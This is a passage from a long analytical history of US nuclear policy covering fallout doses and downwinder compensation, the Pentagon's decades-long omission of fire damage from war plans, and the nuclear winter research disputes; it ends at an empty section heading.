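| Congressional testimony, 1959 | Average American infant or young child, from milk sampled in 1957–58 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Knapp, 1963 | St. George infant on local milk, Harry only | 76–380 |
| Tamplin and a colleague, 1966 | St. George infants, tests of 1952–55 | 120 |
| National Cancer Institute, 1997 | Average American child, all Nevada tests | 6–14 |
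| National Cancer Institute, 1997 | Children in the 24 worst counties | 27–112 |

Ortmeyer and Makhijani put the new national average at 15 to 70 times the dose previously reported to Congress, and their arithmetic is correct. The comparison is a little unfair, because the old figure rested on sixteen months of milk samples and the new one covers the whole period of testing. The old figure also originated with Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, rather than with the Commission. The more serious criticism is that people were still citing it in 1997, more than thirty years after a scientist in the Commission's own Fallout Studies Branch had shown how much higher doses could be.

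The institute predicted 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers from these doses. It held preliminary results for about four years before releasing them, saying the report was unfinished. The institute is a health agency with no weapons program to defend, so delay alone does not prove that an agency is protecting a security mission.

Studies of actual patients have given more modest results. In 1990 a University of Utah team compared 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia in Utah with 5,330 who had died of other causes. Across all ages and types of leukaemia, the link with fallout was weak and could have been due to chance. It was strong for acute leukaemia in people who were under 20 when exposed and died before 1964. This is close to the pattern in Weiss's cluster, but some of the same deaths must appear in both studies, so the Utah study does not independently confirm Weiss's. In 1993 researchers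 reported 19 thyroid tumours, benign and malignant, among 2,473 people from the old school survey. The risk of a tumour rose with dose, but there were too few cancers to be sure that this held for cancer alone.

The National Research Council reviewed the evidence at Congress's request and concluded in 2005 that fallout was in most cases unlikely to have been a substantial cause of a person's cancer. This is compatible with the National Cancer Institute's prediction, because even if fallout adds thousands of cases, a much larger number would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which cases fallout caused.

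### Compensation and the rules today

The downwind residents won no compensation in court. Nearly 1,200 people sued, and the trial judge decided 24 of their claims as test cases, ruling for the plaintiffs in nine. In 1987 the appeal court overturned all nine awards without deciding whether fallout had caused the illnesses. Judge Logan explained that federal law protects the government from claims over decisions that it leaves to officials' discretion, even if they abuse it. The plaintiffs' case rested on the argument that the government could have made better plans, which Logan wrote was "probably correct" but not enough to make the government liable.

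Congress instead provided compensation through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which gave 50,000 dollars to people who had lived in listed counties during the tests and later developed a listed disease. They did not have to prove that fallout was the cause. The Act gave the sheep ranchers nothing. Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) reported that the House Judiciary Committee had deleted their part of the bill because, according to the bill's sponsor, Congress did not want to deal with sheep deaths. The programme lapsed in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it, raised the payment to 100,000 dollars and extended it to all of Utah and to New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb had exploded in 1945. Claims are open until the end of 2027.

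The linear no-threshold model, which Gofman and Tamplin used, became the basis of American radiation protection, along with the principle that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, to reconsider both and issue final rules within 18 months. In January 2026 the Energy Department, which inherited the old Commission's weapons laboratories, dropped the second principle from its own rules. Scientists do disagree about the effects of very low doses, where the evidence is thin for the same reason as in Utah, so a review is defensible in itself. The order also requires the regulator to consult the Environmental Protection Agency, the Energy Department and the Department of Defense about new limits.

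## Fire damage left out of nuclear war plans

The Atomic Energy Commission played down the harm its bombs did at home. More strangely, the officers who planned nuclear war underestimated for decades the damage such bombs would do to an enemy. They calculated destruction by blast and left out fire, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) tries to explain why they left it out.

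Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents, summarises the result. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down buildings nearby. Less than a mile away, at Pentagon City, air pressure would jump by 36 pounds per square inch (psi), about as much as it did directly beneath the Hiroshima bomb. Within tens of minutes a single mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles and kill everyone in it. Circles of that size have radii of about 3.6 and 4.5 miles. (The published upper radius is 6.4 miles, which looks like 4.6 with the digits reversed.)

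### How to predict blast and fire

A nuclear explosion sends out a shock wave that squeezes buildings from all sides, and the wind behind it pushes them over. Engineers describe the squeeze by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure. *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (Postol, 1986) describes what happens to a wooden house four miles from a one-megaton explosion. The shock arrives 16 seconds after the flash with an overpressure of 5 psi and winds above 150 miles an hour, and the house collapses.

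The heat of a nuclear explosion travels as light and arrives almost at once, so a house is already smoking when the blast wave reaches it. In a mass fire, or firestorm, fires that start together over a wide area heat an enormous volume of air. That air rises, and cooler air rushes in along the ground at up to hurricane force.

The reach of the two effects depends differently on a weapon's yield, W. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so the distance at which it delivers a given amount of energy grows with the square root, less whatever the air absorbs:

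$$R_{\text{blast}} \propto W^{1/3} \qquad R_{\text{heat}} \propto W^{1/2}$$

A 300-kiloton weapon causes blast damage over about 7 times the area that the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb did, and intense heat over up to 20 times the area. Fire therefore matters more for modern weapons than it did in 1945.

By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence could predict blast damage well. They gave each type of target a vulnerability number, which described how well it stood up to pressure and wind. A planner who knew the number and the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst could work out the probability of a given level of damage. Eden (2020), in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, explains how this fits into a larger sum, the damage expectancy:

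$$\text{damage expectancy} = P_{\text{survives}} \times P_{\text{works}} \times P_{\text{gets through}} \times P_{\text{damage}}$$

The terms are the chances that the weapon survives until launch, works, gets past the defences, and then does the required damage. A planner might aim for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to a certain class of factory.

Fire needs a longer calculation. The physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small, who worked for a Pentagon contractor, published one in the early 1980s. In the formula that Brode and Small, in *Fire in Targeting Urban/Industrial Areas*, used, the heat Q that reaches a target at distance S is

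$$Q = k\,\frac{W}{S^{2}}\left(1+\frac{\beta S}{V}\right)e^{-\alpha S/V}$$

where V is how far a person can see that day, α and β describe how air absorbs and scatters light, and k is a constant. For a one-megaton explosion they gave a building a 10 percent chance of burning down at 11 calories per square centimetre, 50 percent at 22 and 90 percent at 33, on the assumption that curtains, bedding or armchairs would catch first. They added the fires that blast starts by disrupting electrical equipment, open flames and fuel supplies. Then they doubled the probability at each point to allow for fire spreading between buildings.

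Several of these inputs change with the weather. A cloud layer that absorbs three-quarters of the heat halves the heat's range. When Brode and Small varied nine factors together, the radius within which half the buildings would burn differed by a factor of 2 (4 in area) between moderately pessimistic and moderately optimistic assumptions, and by a factor of 5 (25 in area) between more extreme ones. They still called fire damage "quantifiable and predictable", because even their conservative assumptions had it reaching farther than blast damage. In the abstract of their longer report, *Fire Damage and Strategic Targeting* (1983), however, they claimed a greater range than blast only for "less conservative" assumptions.

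How much farther fire reaches than blast also depends on what counts as blast damage. CISAC's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes the book's claim that a firestorm would extend "two to five times farther" than blast. Scaling Postol's figure for a wooden house down to 300 kilotons gives a 5 psi circle of about 22 square miles. Eden's fire over Washington covers roughly two to three times that area, so it reaches less than twice as far. The blast circle is smaller, and the ratio higher, for a heavy concrete factory, which can withstand more than 5 psi. Eden's more cautious statement, that counting fire would at least double the damage, fits the Pentagon example better.

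### How planners came to ignore fire

Eden attributes the omission to the planners' organisational frame, their settled way of defining problems. She adapted the idea from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who had applied it to communities of engineers. An organisation's history and goals determine which experts it recruits. Those experts study the problems they were trained to solve, and their results become handbooks and routines. Later staff concentrate on the questions they can answer with those routines.

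In the Second World War, American air commanders aimed to destroy particular factories and rail yards by precision bombing, so they needed to know how explosives damaged structures. After Japan's surrender, the government's bombing survey sent investigators to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to measure blast. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, writes that in several reports the investigators expressed annoyance that the fires had hindered their measurements. Civil engineers who understood how buildings respond to shocks later helped design the targeting method, but no fire specialists had a comparable role.

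The weapons tests of the 1950s widened the gap between what the Pentagon knew about blast and what it knew about fire. In March 1953 the government built a wooden house in Nevada, took care that it would not burn, and filmed a nuclear blast tearing it apart. Postol writes that engineers gave such houses white paint to reflect the heat, metal blinds, fire-resistant roof shingles, and no gas or electricity. John Lewis, who planned weapons tests for the Defense Department until 1974, recalled in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that engineers kept heat experiments apart from blast experiments to avoid "unwanted synergy". This was sensible, because a fire would have made it harder to measure what pressure does to a wall. But after ten years of such tests, the Pentagon had a great deal of data on blast and little on how blast and heat combine in a city.

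Eden's theory faces an obvious difficulty because the same air force had burned down much of Tokyo in March 1945, so its commanders knew what fire could do. A plausible explanation, consistent with the theory, is that an organisation keeps knowledge only if somebody has the job of keeping it, and the fire specialists did not get that job. But then the wartime goal of precision bombing cannot explain the omission by itself, and what happened to the staff after the war matters at least as much.

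### Objections from inside the government

Senior officials were told about the possibility of fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, predicted that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. They presented their findings widely, up to President Truman.

In 1960 the Pentagon set up the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at the Air Force's bomber headquarters in Nebraska. Its first plan counted damage from blast but not from fire, and drew complaints almost at once. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had a general write to the head of the staff that this was perhaps raising weapons requirements "unrealistically". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of the Navy, told his senior officers that many firestorms were certain, and that buildings wrecked beyond repair at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's definition of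 damage. Two months before President Eisenhower left office, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him about the neglect of fire. Eisenhower said the briefing "frightened the devil out of me".

The planning staff answered in an internal study of June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and gave Nagasaki as an example of a city that had not had one. Postol disputes the example, arguing that Nagasaki's valley acted as a fireplace, with the fire running up the slope as if up a flue. The planners were also uncertain whether a missile's engine would start, and they handled that by assigning a probability. They assigned none to fire, which had the same effect on the damage total as assigning it a probability of zero.

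Senior officials had limited means of forcing a change. Eden writes that presidential guidance left the military much freedom over the details. The planners turned their instructions into their own manual, the "Blue Book", and for many years officials above them did not know it existed. Pressure from above is therefore a poor explanation for the omission, which continued after a defence secretary objected to it.

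### The attempt to add fire

Other parts of the government did study fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists the proceedings of civil defence meetings on fire research, held in California almost every year from 1967 to 1974. These researchers wanted to know how fire would spread from building to building and whether anyone could put it out. Approached this way, fire seemed too dependent on local detail to predict. Brode and Postol instead treated a burning city as one large heat source, in which the number of simultaneous fires matters more than the path of any one of them. Eden found this approach more convincing, partly because Postol could explain why smaller-scale models went wrong.

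Brode had studied blast for the first few decades of his career. From 1980 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, paid him and his colleagues to work on fire. They fitted their results into the existing system, so that a target could have a vulnerability number for fire as well as blast. One of their later reports included 288 worked examples and a computer program.

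The planners kept putting off a decision. Zimmerman, whose hostile review of Eden's book appeared in 2005, later listed some of the delays the book records. Officials asked whether the difference in damage was worth "the time and cost". They wanted more work done, probably for another year. A 1988 letter to Brode indicated that fire predictions were still a long way off. In the early 1990s, the planning staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, cancelled the research.

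Colley gave Eden two reasons for leaving out fire. He believed that nobody could predict it and that the planners did not need to. "Fire is gravy", he told her, and the attack was already "very, very devastating" without it. The second reason makes sense for an officer whose task is to destroy a list of targets, because a factory flattened by blast counts as destroyed whether or not the ruins burn. The fire still matters to people who live two miles from the factory.

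### Did leaving out fire justify more warheads?

A simple wish to conceal harm is a poor explanation for leaving fire damage out of the plans. Officials protecting a weapons programme in this way would normally understate what the weapons do to their own citizens or to bystanders. Understating what they do to the enemy makes an expensive arsenal look less effective. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, suggested that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared the public would. Eden had looked for signs of either and found none.

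A better argument from self-interest is that planners who count less damage from each bomb can ask for more bombs. The introduction to Eden's *City on Fire* (2004), a magazine article drawn from the book, states that by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary". Gates made a similar complaint in 1960.

The damage formula suggests that leaving out fire raised weapons requirements, but more for some targets than others. Suppose a weapon has a 90 percent chance each of surviving until launch, working, and getting through. It then reaches its target only 73 percent of the time, so one weapon cannot meet a 90 percent goal even if it is certain to destroy whatever it reaches. The planner assigns a second one whether or not fire is counted. Fire also adds almost nothing to the damage to a missile silo buried in concrete. Counting fire would reduce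 requirements mainly in cities, where one fire could destroy several targets that planners had given separate warheads, or where a smaller weapon would be enough.

The best evidence that anyone left fire out for this reason is a 1957 letter from John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Morse described a Pentagon study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects and concluded that lower-yield weapons could achieve the desired destruction. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. But the only bonus effect Morse names is fallout. Burr thinks the study was a forerunner of an attack on Air Force planning by the Army and the Navy, which had their own reasons to want the Air Force to need fewer bombs.

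The timing fits self-interest less well. Air Force analysts concentrated on blast from the start, when bombs were scarce ("every round was precious", Zimmerman notes) and they had most to gain from counting every kind of damage. Rivalry between services doesn't easily explain Colley's role either, since he was an admiral. The head of the Navy had attacked the planning staff in 1960 for ignoring fire, yet three decades later Colley, a naval officer serving on that staff, ended the work that would have included it. Officers' views on fire seem to have depended on their job rather than their service, as Eden's theory predicts. The staff as a whole may also have been protecting its own methods and importance, which would produce the same pattern, and the record doesn't rule that out.

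### The dispute with Zimmerman

In his review, Zimmerman accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only "government at work as usual". He wrote that planners were poorly paid and worked in secrecy under great pressure, and that there was no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He also argued that there was no secret to uncover, because the physicist Hans Bethe had published maps in 1950 comparing the effects of a small and a very large bomb.

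Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), denying that she had alleged a conspiracy and saying she had argued "vigorously" against organisational interests as the explanation. Brode and Lewis, both insiders, agreed there had been no conspiracy and defended the book. Lewis thought his colleagues had lapsed into "group-think". Zimmerman had also misdescribed Eden's example as a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level, and he apologised for this in Physics Today (2005).

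He then made a better objection, that a fair comparison with Hiroshima required Eden to have the bomb explode at about 5,000 feet, because a higher burst spreads blast damage over a wider area. Brode had already defended the low burst in his letter responding to the original review. He considered it reasonable for this target because it would put about 140 psi on the Pentagon and its underground floors. Brode and Small had found that, for a 300-kiloton bomb, varying the height of burst between about 1,300 and 4,700 feet hardly changes the reach of the heat. Raising the burst would therefore have enlarged the blast circle but barely changed the area burned. Eden's scenario is a realistic attack on the Pentagon, but it exaggerates the usual gap between how far fire and blast damage reach.

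Zimmerman excuses the neglect of fire damage by pointing to the missing calculations. This is a reasonable argument for the early years, since no handbook in 1955 gave planners a fire radius. Brode believed that fire predictions could have entered the plans in 1948, 1954 or 1958, but he was judging the importance of his own subject. Still, the methods appeared within a few years of the Pentagon paying for them, so their earlier absence was partly a result of the neglect itself.

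He also objected to Eden's comparisons with civilian failures such as the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed in the wind in 1940. Engineers learned quickly from those failures, whereas the targeting agencies "did not change for five decades". This criticism is fair, but the theory can accommodate it. A bridge collapse shows that the engineers left something out, but no one has ever carried out a nuclear war plan, so no one has seen its damage estimates fail.

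Eden's argument also depends on Brode and Postol being right about the physics. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked whether Brode's computer model, borrowed from other work, relied on fudge factors. After some preliminary enquiries, Eden replied that scientists who model weapons effects use fewer fudge factors than bomb designers do. She conceded that the physical world might still turn out to be different from what Brode and Postol predicted.

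### Doubt or resistance?

The planners held fire to a stricter standard than they held other uncertain quantities. They had a respectable reason, because an officer who must guarantee the destruction of a target should not rely on damage that fog might prevent. An official who wants to know how many civilians an attack might kill should make the opposite assumption and count any fire that could plausibly happen. Yet Postol found that government agencies used blast for both purposes, scaling up Hiroshima's casualty rates by overpressure alone. His own rough estimate was that large weapons exploding in or near cities would kill two to four times as many people as the official method predicted. A limited attack on industry might kill more people than the government expected from an attack aimed at the population itself. (The smoke might do further harm by cooling the climate, which became a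 separate dispute.)

There is little evidence that planners told others anything different from what they believed. Eden found no fear among them that the public would learn the details of their calculations, and what Colley told her was consistent with his decision. This counts against deliberate concealment, although the papers on the cancellation were still secret in 2004.

The record on control over money and publication is worse. Colley stopped the research when it was close to use, and if Morse described the destruction of the 1957 study accurately, that was plainly suppression. The clearest sign of resistance before 1980 is that the planners didn't study the uncertainty they cited. They called fire unpredictable while the government was running weapons tests that could have made it more predictable, and they lost that chance in 1963, when a treaty ended explosions in the open air.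 The Defense Nuclear Agency then did much to repair the failure by funding research for ten years. Because that research gave the planners an alternative to assuming zero fire damage, the cancellation is harder to explain as caution.

The Pentagon showed some renewed interest in fire damage in the late 1990s. Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000 and spoke at a workshop on the subject in 2004. His written account of the workshop is subtitled "You Can't Get There from Here". Two years later Eden wrote that the people who wanted fire in the war plans had lost, and that this had not changed.

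## Nuclear winter and the Pentagon

War planners left fire out of their damage estimates, so they had no reason to ask where the smoke would go. Almost nobody else considered the smoke either. A National Academy of Sciences committee that studied dust, fallout and ozone loss in the mid-1970s paid it little attention, as did a congressional office that studied the immediate destruction in 1979. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, calculated that smoke from burning forests and cities could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks.

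A year later another group estimated how cold the ground beneath the smoke would get. The secretary of defense's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the problem (Burr, 2024, *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, another collection of declassified documents). The oversight can be explained without a cover-up, because people who had learned to think of nuclear weapons as sources of blast and radiation overlooked the smoke, and many of them had no weapons programme to defend.

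### From burning cities to failed harvests

Warheads would set fire to cities, oil stores and forests near their targets. Hot air would carry some of the soot from these fires upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It absorbs sunlight, so the ground below cools, rainfall declines and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

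The weight of soot that reaches the stratosphere, M, is a product of five quantities:

$$M = A \times F \times b \times s \times h$$

Scientists calculate the amount of soot by multiplying five quantities: the area that burns (A), the weight of fuel on each square kilometre (F), the share of that fuel that burns (b), the share of burned fuel that turns into soot (s), and the share of the soot that rises high enough to affect the climate (h). All five have to be estimated, so the errors multiply too. A study that sets three of them at twice their true values will predict eight times the true amount of soot.

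If there are m grams of soot above each square metre of ground, the fraction of direct sunlight that gets through is

$$e^{-km}$$

where k is the area that one gram can shade. Soot is very black, so 5 square metres is a plausible value. Blocking 90 percent of the light then takes a little under half a gram per square metre, or about 120 million tonnes over the whole northern hemisphere. That is less than 1 percent of the 13 billion tonnes of fuel that Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, assumed would burn in a superpower war. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

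The first temperature estimates appeared in a paper in the journal *Science* in December 1983. Richard Turco of R&D Associates, a defence contractor, wrote it with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA's Ames Research Center and the astronomer Carl Sagan of Cornell University. Members of the group had worked with Harold Brode, whose fire predictions the targeting staff never adopted. TTAPS, as the paper is usually called after their initials, predicted that in a war of 5,000 megatons land temperatures would fall to about −20 °C after a month and stay below normal for 300 days.

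They also calculated that as little as 100 megatons could cool the land by 20 to 40 °C. Sagan then argued that the world should cut its arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, consulted scientists with differing views for its report *Nuclear Winter* (1986), and most of them doubted that anyone could name such a number. The cooling depends on how much smoke rises and how high, and a warhead over an oil refinery makes far more smoke than one over a desert silo.

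TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculates changes only with height. The model's planet was all land or all ocean, so the sea could not warm the coasts. It had no seasons, and smoke covered the whole hemisphere from the first day. Critics pointed out that leaving out the sea's warming effect and spreading the smoke immediately made the cold too severe or too sudden. TTAPS had acknowledged that oceans would make the cold milder.

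Three-dimensional models divide the atmosphere into boxes (in the 1980s each was about the size of Colorado) and simulate how wind, rain and sunlight act on the smoke. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, described their first results in a report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). According to the report, rain might remove a substantial amount of smoke while it was still spreading, but sunlight would heat the rest and lift it, which would keep it in the air longer. A war in summer would do much more harm than one in winter. In 2007, a group under Alan Robock of Rutgers University ran a modern climate model with as much smoke as a superpower war might produce.

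| Study | Scenario | Predicted cooling |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20 °C after a month |
| Livermore, 1983 | 5,300 megatons | 5–10 °C on average over northern land, up to 30 °C in places |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 6,500 megatons | 10–25 °C over northern land in summer, for several weeks |
| Models of the early 1990s | Superpower war | 10–20 °C on average over land |
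| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 150 million tonnes of smoke | 7–8 °C averaged over the globe, for years |

The figures measure different things, since land cools more than the globe as a whole. Even so, the predicted cold has become less deep than in TTAPS and much longer. (GAO printed the Academy's figure as 50 to 77 °F, apparently because somebody converted a drop of 10 to 25 °C as if it were a thermometer reading. The drop is 18 to 45 °F.)

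### What the Pentagon accepted

The Defense Nuclear Agency, which also paid for Brode's work on fire, agreed early in 1983 to fund the Academy's study, months before TTAPS appeared in print. The Academy's committee reported in December 1984 that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but it declined to endorse any particular temperature estimate.

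The agency's private view was similar. In February 1984 its programme coordinator, Peter Lunn, listed "very large uncertainties in critical parameters" directly above "serious potential for severe consequences" in a set of briefing slides, *Global Effects of Nuclear War*. One chart labelled the cooling "atmospheric trauma". Livermore's internal report of August 1983 had also combined alarming numbers with long caveats. The report admitted, for example, that its calculations let rain and wind clean the air at normal rates, which was wrong for a sky full of smoke. It described its results as in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS.

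In public, Weinberger accepted the basic mechanism and quoted the Academy's conclusion at length. He called the one-dimensional TTAPS model a valuable research tool and wrote that he did not mean his list of its deficiencies as criticism. He also quoted a Pentagon science panel's judgment that the evidence ruled out neither months of frost nor the absence of any lasting effect. Weinberger was vaguer than Lunn about how bad the effects might be, but the department does fairly well on the test that compares private views with public ones, because he did not publicly deny what his staff believed.

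His choice of examples was less even-handed. He illustrated the uncertainty in the smoke estimates with a new Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found 30 times less smoke than TTAPS in July and almost 300 times less in January. The study was relevant, and he added that researchers were trying to resolve the difference, but it left out cities, which hold more fuel per square kilometre and make blacker smoke. He didn't pair the study with Livermore's estimate of up to 30 °C of cooling, which came from a weapons laboratory and would have been hard to dismiss as anti-nuclear politics.

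### Why the policy did not change

Congress had asked Weinberger what the science implied for targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence. He answered that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". In the preface he wrote that after each earlier scare about the global effects of nuclear war, the government had concluded that its basic policy would be right even if the effect proved very widespread and very severe. If that is so, research on smoke could not have changed the policy, and uncertainty was not the real reason for keeping it.

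A respectable argument for Weinberger's position is that deterrence is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and a worse war is a stronger reason to prevent it. Some people had suggested that fear of nuclear winter alone would now restrain the Soviet Union. Weinberger replied that the United States could not rely on Soviet leaders to believe in an effect that American scientists were still arguing about. This supports having a deterrent, but it does not determine how many warheads the country needs, how powerful they should be or which should be aimed at targets inside cities.

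He also used the uncertain science when it helped. The possibility of climatic effects, he wrote, "adds urgency" to the programme of new weapons, because newer ones were more accurate and had lower yields. He suggested that even a basic missile defence might limit the damage to the climate more than any arms cut the Soviet Union would soon accept. So the evidence was too weak to justify changing a programme but strong enough to justify speeding one up. This is the clearest sign in the affair of a stricter standard for unwelcome conclusions. (Sagan did something similar when he built a disarmament proposal on a threshold that his own field could not establish.)

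Sagan attacked the report at a House hearing that March for "grave omissions", including the effects on food, plants, animals and society. He said he would give it a D in a graduate seminar, or perhaps a C minus. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan and wouldn't even give him an F. *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the exchange. Sagan also proposed a joint American and Soviet research team. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. His distrust had some basis, since many American scientists told GAO that Soviet climate models were weak and that Soviet researchers had not shared data on fires. Congress was also dissatisfied with the report and ordered Weinberger to redo it by March 1986.

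Weinberger had left out the effects on living things because, he wrote, nobody could yet draw "competent conclusions" about them. A panel of agricultural scientists soon estimated the effects on crops without predicting how cold it would get, and published its work in the Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988). The panel took a range of temperature drops from an international study and ran them through computer models of maize and soybean growth. A fall of 5 to 15 °C, even for a short time, could destroy the crops of the northern mid-latitudes or severely reduce them for at least one season.

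The panel added that farming in the countries at war might collapse even without a nuclear winter, for lack of fuel, fertiliser, pesticides or transport. This supports officials who asked what nuclear winter could add to the horrors everyone already knew, but only for the countries that fight. A neutral country with its railways and refineries intact could still lose its harvest to the cold.

The Defense Department and the National Security Council belonged to the committee that sponsored the review, and its chairman recorded that the member agencies had raised no substantive objections. The president's science adviser, William Graham, was more guarded. In his covering letter, he fairly pointed out that the panel had found the method sound without endorsing the international study's conclusions, and that the study's authors had since changed some faulty data.

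### Money, targets and publication

The Pentagon's spending on nuclear winter rose from 400,000 dollars in fiscal 1983 to a planned 2.5 million in fiscal 1986. This sixfold increase makes it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted to suppress the question. The whole government spent 3.5 million dollars on the subject in 1985. Government and university scientists drafted options for 1986 ranging from no increase to a total of 14 million, and considered up to 50 million in new money over five years. The White House approved 5.5 million, which the Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation had to take from their other programmes.

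Some of the scientists doubted that the total increase of $2 million was enough, because observing one large fire from the air could cost between $400,000 and $1 million. The drafters had also wanted a full-time manager. They instead got a coordinating committee that could advise the agencies but not directly control their money.

The gaps in the research matter more than the amount spent on it. GAO pointed out that outside scientists had to guess which targets the United States would attack, because the war plans were secret. The Pentagon could have asked people with clearances to estimate the smoke from its actual plans and published only the total. But an official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the auditors that target planners still counted only blast damage, and neither of the draft options for expanding the programme included new money for data on targets. The department studied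 the physical uncertainties it cited, but the documents show no similar effort on the uncertainty about targets, the one it was best placed to reduce.

The Pentagon did pay a consulting firm, Palomar, to think about policy. Lunn's slides list $70,000 for this in 1984, compared with $200,000 for work on the "Soviet view". Palomar delivered its report in the summer of 1985, too late for Weinberger to use in March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the consultants told the department that its planners ignored how much smoke and dust each target would produce. They warned that threats to use a few weapons might lose credibility if even a limited attack could endanger the attacker, and that smoke could blind missile-defence sensors. The newspaper obtained the unreleased report from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act.

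Officials sometimes tried to control what others published, though more mildly than the Atomic Energy Commission had over fallout. Burr writes that two of the TTAPS authors who worked for NASA faced some pressure not to present their results. Fear of displeasing the White House is a more plausible explanation than NASA's own mission, which did not depend on nuclear weapons. The White House science office thought GAO's review gave the theory too much validity and asked GAO to change its tone. It also asked GAO to delete the funding options, saying it had supplied them in confidence. GAO kept them and said that nobody had mentioned confidentiality until it showed officials a draft. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which had more at stake, told GAO that the review was technically correct.

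Livermore's 1983 study carried a notice against distribution outside the laboratory and became public only decades later. Such notices were common on preliminary work, and one of the study's leaders, Michael MacCracken, later published openly on the subject. The Air Force also cleared its own study for public release, *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988).

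### A war between India and Pakistan

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War. When it resumed in 2007, most studies modelled a smaller war in which India and Pakistan each dropped 50 bombs about the size of the one used on Hiroshima. In 2014 Michael Mills, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian institute in Colorado, modelled this war with Robock, Toon (by then at the University of Colorado) and another colleague. They started with 5 million tonnes of soot, which by the formula above would block only about 5 percent of direct sunlight if spread evenly over the globe. Even so, the world in their model cooled by 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years.

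In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other weapons-design laboratory, studied the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. Their simulation showed some cooling in the first few years, but they thought longer effects unlikely. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen, a colleague of Mills, replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had simulated a fire unlike the mass fires that would break out in crowded South Asian cities. In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated smoke that rose high enough to cause more cooling than Los Alamos had found, but the climate recovered sooner than in the 2014 study. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) attributes the difference between Mills's and Reisner's results to how high the soot rises. The height depends mainly on how much fuel the cities contain and whether a firestorm forms.

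More fuel per square kilometre produces more soot and a hotter fire, which is more likely to become a firestorm. The rising air in a firestorm can carry soot into the stratosphere. With less fuel, the wind drives the fire along the ground in a line, and rain removes most of the smoke. In the formula for M, a change in F therefore also changes h, so a modest disagreement about what is inside Indian and Pakistani buildings can change whether a study predicts damage to the world's harvests.

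Robock and Toon's group based the burned area on Hiroshima, about 13 square kilometres for each bomb. This assumes that modern concrete cities would burn like a wooden one. The Los Alamos team calculated the fire from physical principles, but its result depends on the neighbourhood it chose to simulate. Improving the climate model would not settle the disagreement, since both sides used the same one. Better surveys of urban fuel and better data on large city fires would help much more. Until those exist, a government that considers the two sides equally likely to be right should plan for an even chance of serious cooling.

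### Do results follow the employer?

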